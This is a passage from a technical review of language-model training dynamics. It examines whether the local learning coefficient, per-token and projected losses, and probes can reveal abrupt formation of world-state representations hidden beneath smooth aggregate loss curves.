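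Weak localization also has problems. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the sampling in Pythia-1B. Under standard localization, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected little except the localization. Billa's negative result is therefore stronger evidence against one way of estimating the LLC than against the LLC itself. Some positive results from large models may deserve the same caution.

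No one has used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues object that, as with other early warnings, researchers detect changes in the LLC after training has finished and match them to events they already know about. The LLC is still useful for deciding where to look in a completed run.

### The missing joint measurement

No published study appears to have measured the LLC, the loss and the decodability of a world state at the same checkpoints, even retrospectively, though one may exist.

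Ji and colleagues come closest. They tested Pythia-1B on nested brackets, where the model has to close the most recent bracket that is still open. The hidden state includes the nesting depth and the type of the last open bracket, and its exact value is known at every position. They used interventions to identify a circuit for the task, and measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at each of Pythia's public checkpoints. To avoid the sampling problem, they sampled only within a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same.

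Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence of when any one component took on its role. An estimate closer to the LLC, which counts the directions that the predictions constrain, tracked the changes across all components taken together, but not the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. These results mainly compare geometry with causal effect, which is a separate question from whether the geometry turns when nesting depth becomes readable.

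The LLC probably misses some world-state representations, because it depends on the weights only through the loss and so cannot detect a representation that affects no output. In the two-number model, if the readout $b$ is zero, changing the signal $a$ does not change the loss, even if a probe can read the signal perfectly. A quiet feature that forms early in a plateau may similarly have a readout close to zero.

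If a world state matters for only a few tokens, the estimated LLC can dilute its formation much as the aggregate loss does. The theoretical LLC ignores steepness, so a direction that affects one token in a thousand should count as much as one that affects them all, but the estimate depends on steepness. With $n\beta = 22$ and $\gamma = 100$, as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, suppose the loss has a second derivative of 100 along a direction on the tokens it affects. If the direction affects every token, it adds 0.48 to the estimate. If it affects one in a thousand, the second derivative of the average loss is only 0.1 and the direction adds 0.01. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work that estimates the LLC for parts of a network or on selected data. Selecting the tokens that depend on the world state would be the counterpart of measuring the loss on that subset.

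Othello would again be a convenient test case, and LLC estimation is practical for small networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports that it takes around one hour per training run on a specialised processor. The LLC would be a better marker than the loss if it changed direction when the board became decodable, while the loss on the relevant moves was still flat. If it changed direction only when that loss began to fall, it would add little to the loss on a well-chosen subset of moves.

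The comparison would need a stricter test than whether some boundary lies near the onset. With 100 checkpoints, four well-separated boundaries and a tolerance of five checkpoints on either side, an onset placed at random would fall near a boundary 44 per cent of the time. The researchers would also have to choose the smoothing and the tolerance before looking at the curves.

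## How often abrupt changes hide under a smooth average loss

A drop of 2 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.002 nats, which can easily be less than the measurement noise. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats, so two measurements of the same network on different text would typically differ by more than the drop.

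A single abrupt change could go unnoticed because the average loss dilutes it. Some researchers propose that smooth loss curves consist largely of abrupt changes, each too small to see. If they are right, a world-state representation could form abruptly at almost any point on a smooth curve.

### How sharp drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a network learns many separate things, and each lowers the aggregate loss by the same small amount along a logistic curve of width $w$. Each drop takes about $4.4w$ steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. If the drops come at regular intervals, the smoothness of their sum depends only on the ratio of the interval to $w$. The table gives the slope of the summed curve as a multiple of its average slope.

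| Interval between drops | Steepest slope | Shallowest slope |
|---|---|---|
| $2w$ | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| $4w$ | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| $10w$ | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| $20w$ | 5.0 | 0.002 |

When the drops are spaced $2w$ apart, about two are under way at any moment and their sum is almost a straight line. When they are $20w$ apart, the sum looks like a staircase. Random timing makes the sum bumpier, but enough overlap still smooths it. With an average of 100 drops under way at once, the slope typically varies by about 9 per cent.

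A smooth average loss is compatible with hidden abrupt changes but isn't evidence for them, because the network could also produce it by learning many things slowly. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at the separate curves that make up the average.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines the loss curves of a million individual tokens, each in its own context. The researchers divided training into ten intervals and picked five tokens with a strong signal from each interval. The loss on these tokens consistently fell from a higher to a lower level within a limited stretch of training, at widely different times for different tokens. Tokens with slow or noisy curves were unlikely to be picked, so the examples show that localized drops happen throughout training, but not what share of tokens have one.

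### From separate skills to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of many small drops into a theory. Researchers had found that the average loss of language models falls as a power law when the models get larger or see more data. Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of examples that need quantum number $k$ also follows a power law:

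$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and the zeta function $\zeta$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each example needs exactly one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that example from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

because the quanta it still lacks account for a share of examples that shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$. To get a curve over training, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. After $S$ steps, $n$ is then proportional to $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess loss falls as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

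They tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to say whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. Additional bits tell it which subtask applies. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the frequencies of the subtasks give these values:

| Subtask | Share of examples | Fall in average loss once learned | Predicted learning time |
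|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | 0.24 nats | 1 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 0.0095 nats | 25 |
| 100th | 0.055% | 0.00038 nats | 630 |
| 500th | 0.0057% | 0.00004 nats | 6,000 |

When a model learns a subtask, the average loss falls by that subtask's share of the examples times $\ln 2$, the loss saved by going from guessing between two answers to being certain of the right one. In the experiment, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

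So discrete skills can produce a power law, but gradual learning can produce the same one. Let $g(u)$ be the fraction of a skill's improvement that remains after $S$ steps, where $u = Sp_k$ measures how often the skill has come up. Replacing the sum over skills with an integral gives

$$L(S) - a \approx (b-a)\sum_k p_k\, g(Sp_k) \;\propto\; S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

for any $g$ that falls fast enough. A sudden step from 1 to 0 and a gradual decline such as $e^{-u}$ lead to the same exponent. The power law comes from the frequencies of the skills, so a language model's power-law loss curve is no evidence that it learns in jumps.

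The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. They call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. More typically, the loss improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several skills help predict them. These curves compare finished models of different sizes, and learning may proceed differently during a single training run.

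### Splitting the loss by example and by weight direction

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on a single token averages over changes in those skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method to separate these changes.

They first split the aggregate loss into one curve per token. They then split each token's curve again, according to the direction in which the weights moved. Between two checkpoints, the weights move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The part of the change in loss on example $x$ that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

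$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of that example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. Suppose a token's loss has slopes of −2 and +1 along two directions, and the weights move by 0.1 and 0.05 along them. The first movement contributes −0.2 nats and the second +0.05, but the ordinary loss shows only their sum, −0.15. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature. They then sum the contributions over successive checkpoints to get a curve for each token and direction, which they call the projected loss.

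At regular intervals during training, they chose the direction along which the loss curved most steeply, among those at right angles to all the directions already chosen. They dropped directions along which the average projected loss rose over training, since these probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, they removed the tokens whose projected loss rose and clustered the rest by the shape of their projected loss curves. Finally, they looked at what the tokens in each cluster had in common. The same token can appear in different clusters for different directions, as it should if predicting it depends on several skills.

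### What the clusters contained

In their first test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums and chose 50 directions over 10,000 training steps. They were interested in each digit's place in the answer and whether it received a carry.

Clustering the ordinary losses mostly grouped digits by their place but not by whether they received a carry. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, 51 per cent of digits received one. That is close to the share expected without clustering, since random digits produce a carry into the tens place 45 per cent of the time and into the hundreds place 49.5 per cent. Clustering the projected losses produced a cluster in which 97 per cent of digits received a carry. This cluster contained 74 per cent of all digits that received a carry, excluding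 those the algorithm discarded as outliers.

The researchers also counted how many clusters had a hidden breakthrough, which they defined as an average break after step 1,000, when the mean loss had flattened. The table compares the curves they clustered and, in the last two rows, other choices of direction.

| Curves clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
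|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected loss, high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| Same, with checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Projected loss, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |

The carry result is fairly robust, since even random directions gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries. The number of hidden breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions, falling by a factor of 11 when they are random. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose high-curvature directions partly because these worked best on this task. The 35.5 per cent figure therefore applies to one way of dividing up the loss and does not measure the share of skills that the network learned abruptly.

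The definition of a breakthrough adds to the uncertainty. It uses the formula that Chen and colleagues devised to date changes in BERT. The formula finds the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. Even a curve that changes slowly has such a point, and the definition sets no minimum sharpness. When the loss is falling, the formula as printed would also pick out the end of a drop, where the curve levels off, instead of its beginning.

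For the second test, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They labelled clusters automatically by parts of speech and then refined the labels by hand. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss for appositive noun phrases (which rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the projected loss for similar phrases in lists. Some of the projected loss curves changed suddenly while the ordinary losses of the same tokens stayed smooth. Clusters of ordinary losses showed breakthroughs only very early in training. The researchers report neither a count of hidden breakthroughs for the English model nor a comparison of the cluster labels with those that random groups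 of tokens would get.

A sudden fall in the projected loss is weaker evidence of an abrupt change than a sudden fall in the ordinary loss on the same tokens. If a group's ordinary loss is smooth, the network's predictions for that group improved smoothly overall, and movement along other directions must have offset the sudden part. The weights may still have changed abruptly, such as when a carrying mechanism started. Researchers could test this by probing for the carry at the same checkpoints, or by undoing the movement along the projected direction to see whether carrying fails.

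### Abilities that appear at random times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for abrupt changes in particular abilities. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random weights. The four tasks were copying a string, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about two people. They tested each task with a single prompt and counted the ability as present once the right token became the model's most likely prediction.

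The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The time of the jump varied widely between runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned the string-copying task. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Runs can have similar smooth losses but acquire the same ability at very different times, so the aggregate loss would be a poor guide to when any one run acquired it.

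To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads was enough to recover most of the jump. This agrees with Gopalani and Hu's finding that attention is a bottleneck in small networks, and extends it to language models. However, Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by how much each raised the probability of the right token on the same prompt, so part of the recovery may be due to how the heads were chosen.

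Scoring prompts individually affects how often abrupt changes appear. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, which is one reason the researchers studied them separately. A score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one, even though the prompts relied on partly the same mechanism. In the 410-million-parameter models, two versions of the copying prompt shared on average about 6 of their 16 most influential heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

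The separate drops were visible in an artificial task where each sequence had 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output depended on three of the inputs. The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps, and each drop came from learning one more output. For one output, the attention of two heads became concentrated on the right inputs between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, just as the loss on that output fell. Learning an output lowers the loss by 0.69 nats on one token in 32, or 0.022 nats on average, which is large enough to see. With a thousand outputs instead of 16, the drops would be much smaller and would probably overlap.

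The same kind of task can produce gradual or abrupt learning. Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on cellular automata, in which each cell's value depends on a window of three cells in the previous row. The loss fell smoothly with short rows and more abruptly as the rows got longer, and with rows of 512 cells the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. Adding a bias towards the right cells removed the plateau at every length. There may be no general figure for how often networks learn abruptly, because that depends on how hard the relevant positions are to find, which varies with the data and the context length.

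### A stable order at unpredictable times

Abilities may appear at different times in different runs, but their order seems more regular. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple and composite tasks. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and the composite task to turn it into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 per cent, then compared the order of tasks between models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 means the same order. Copying came first, and the models generally learned multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning late.

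The agreement depends on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half or 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being able to do the task. But with the fixed threshold, they tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so the correlation partly reflects agreement about which tasks are too hard.

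In 54 of the 76 reported cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. A composite and a component that first appear at the same checkpoint count as being in the right order, and such ties are likely to be common because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. That gap is eight times as long as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so the study gives little evidence about whether any skill appeared abruptly.

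Skills can be learned in a stable order even if the timing of each is random, provided they differ enough in difficulty. A model will learn copying before multi-step arithmetic even if it learns each somewhat early or late. The outputs in the 32-bit task were equally difficult, and the order in which they were learned varied between runs. Similarly, a maze network might form representations of equally common walls in an arbitrary order, but represent walls near the usual starting points first in every run.

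### A threshold in the loss instead of an event

A representation could form at a predictable loss value even if the curve has no plateau or drop there. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) report a possible example in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They measured how much attention each token in a text receives, averaged over all heads and later positions. Across 67 language models, largely the same tokens received the most attention, even after correcting for position.

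They then followed Pythia-410M over 28 checkpoints and compared its attention profile with the average of four finished models from other families. The correlation stayed near zero until the model's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The correlation then rose to 0.84 by the end, with almost all of the rise complete by step 8,000, while the loss was still falling. The researchers describe no plateau or sudden drop in the loss at the threshold.

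Such a threshold is plausible because a network that predicts only from the current token doesn't need attention to other tokens and can't do better than the best possible bigram model. But Maiorca and colleagues fitted their bigram model to just 440 passages, so it was far from the best possible one. A network that had learned only token pairs, but from much more text, could have a loss below 2.51, so the exact level has no special meaning.

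The evidence also comes from one model, one seed and 60 short passages, with no confidence intervals. Because loss falls steadily with training in a single run, we can't tell whether a change depends on the number of steps or on the loss. The threshold would be convincing if models that reached the same loss at very different steps acquired the profile at that loss. Du and colleagues had better evidence of this kind for exam questions, because they compared several models.

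For a world state, researchers could calculate a more meaningful threshold, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach without information about the state. In the addition task, a network that has both digits in the tens column but no information about the carry is left with two possible answers, with probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent. Its average loss on that digit is at least 0.69 nats. If the loss falls below that, the network must be using some information about the carry, whether the fall is sudden or slow.

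### Are abrupt changes everywhere?

Kangaslahti and colleagues say their work supports an earlier speculation that "phase transitions are everywhere". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also calls them a general feature of training, based on one character-level model with 3.6 million parameters. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that abrupt changes can happen while the average loss is smooth, and have happened in several kinds of network. No study appears to have defined a set of internal features in advance and counted how many formed abruptly.

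The known cases are not a random sample, because researchers choose to study changes that look abrupt and illustrate their papers with the clearest curves. Gradual changes are also well documented, such as the fractal pattern of beliefs that Shai and colleagues saw emerge and the smooth growth of localization in the Manhattan taxi network. But localization is measured as a share of intersections, so it could grow smoothly either because each intersection became readable suddenly at a different time or because all of them improved slowly together.

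Some studies begin with a defined population of features, but their checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish a sudden jump from a slow rise. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features in two Pythia models, using sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors down into many components that are each active only occasionally. Its seven checkpoints include steps 0, 1,000 and 10,000, and the later ones are 23,000 to 40,000 steps apart. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares models after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and finds that new features keep arising after performance on the task has levelled off.

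The method used to find features can also determine the answer. He et al. decomposed Pythia-1B's readout into features and found that 24.1 per cent of them peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints closest to the start of training and found the features again, the share was 0.02 per cent for the same model. When they kept the original features but looked only at the same later steps, the share was 25.4 per cent, so the difference came from how they defined the features. A count of abrupt features could change just as much with the method.

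Researchers already know which world-state features to look for, so they could fit a probe for each maze wall or board square and report how long each rise in accuracy took, including slow rises and cases where accuracy never rose. They would also need to define "abrupt" in advance. For example, a rise could count as abrupt if a probe's accuracy goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total gain within a tenth of the steps taken so far. At step 10,000 that means within 1,000 steps, and seeing the shape of the rise would take perhaps four checkpoint gaps, so checkpoints would have to be 250 steps apart. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which would be close enough only from step 40,000 onwards, after most of the known changes.

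Noise can make a slow rise look abrupt or an abrupt one look slow, so the researchers would have to test their procedure on simulated curves with rises of known duration. They would also need enough features for a precise estimate. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen features formed abruptly, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 21 to 39 per cent. The interval would be wider for walls in one maze network, because their representations share weights and may form together, so several training runs would help.

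### When a subset loss shows the change

The advantage of a subset loss over the aggregate loss depends on how many tokens involve the world state. Suppose a fraction $f$ of $N$ tokens depends on the state, the loss on them falls by $\Delta$, and single-token losses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both groups. The size of the drop relative to the standard error is

$$\frac{f\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\ \text{for the aggregate loss},\qquad \frac{\Delta\sqrt{fN}}{\sigma}\ \text{for the subset loss}$$

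Measured in standard errors, the drop is $1/\sqrt{f}$ times as large in the subset loss as in the aggregate loss, or about 32 times when one token in a thousand depends on the state. With the numbers from the start of this section, the drop is 0.7 standard errors in the aggregate loss and 21 in the subset loss. The subset also excludes most of the steady improvement on unrelated tokens, which could hide a drop even without noise.

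The advantage shrinks if the subset contains many tokens that don't depend on the state. If only a tenth of the selected tokens do, a 2-nat drop on those tokens lowers the subset's average loss by 0.2 nats. Researchers should select tokens by changing the hidden state, keeping the visible context plausible, and finding the positions where the right prediction changes. Selecting the tokens whose loss fell most would guarantee a drop even if it had nothing to do with the world state.

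This selection can easily go wrong. In the addition experiment, the ordinary losses on digits with and without a carry were not clearly different, so comparing them would not have revealed when the network learned to carry. This is probably because both groups depend on the carry. If the network can't compute the carry, its prediction is uncertain in both cases, and both improve once it can. The useful subset would be all the tens and hundreds digits, whether or not they received a carry.

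The loss on a subset of tokens can also hide abrupt changes if they happen at different times. If a maze network learned all the walls at once, the loss on tokens that depend on the walls would drop suddenly. If it learned them one at a time, the drops would overlap, and the subset loss could be as smooth as the aggregate. Computing a separate loss for each wall would distinguish the two cases, but each curve would be noisier because it would average over fewer tokens.
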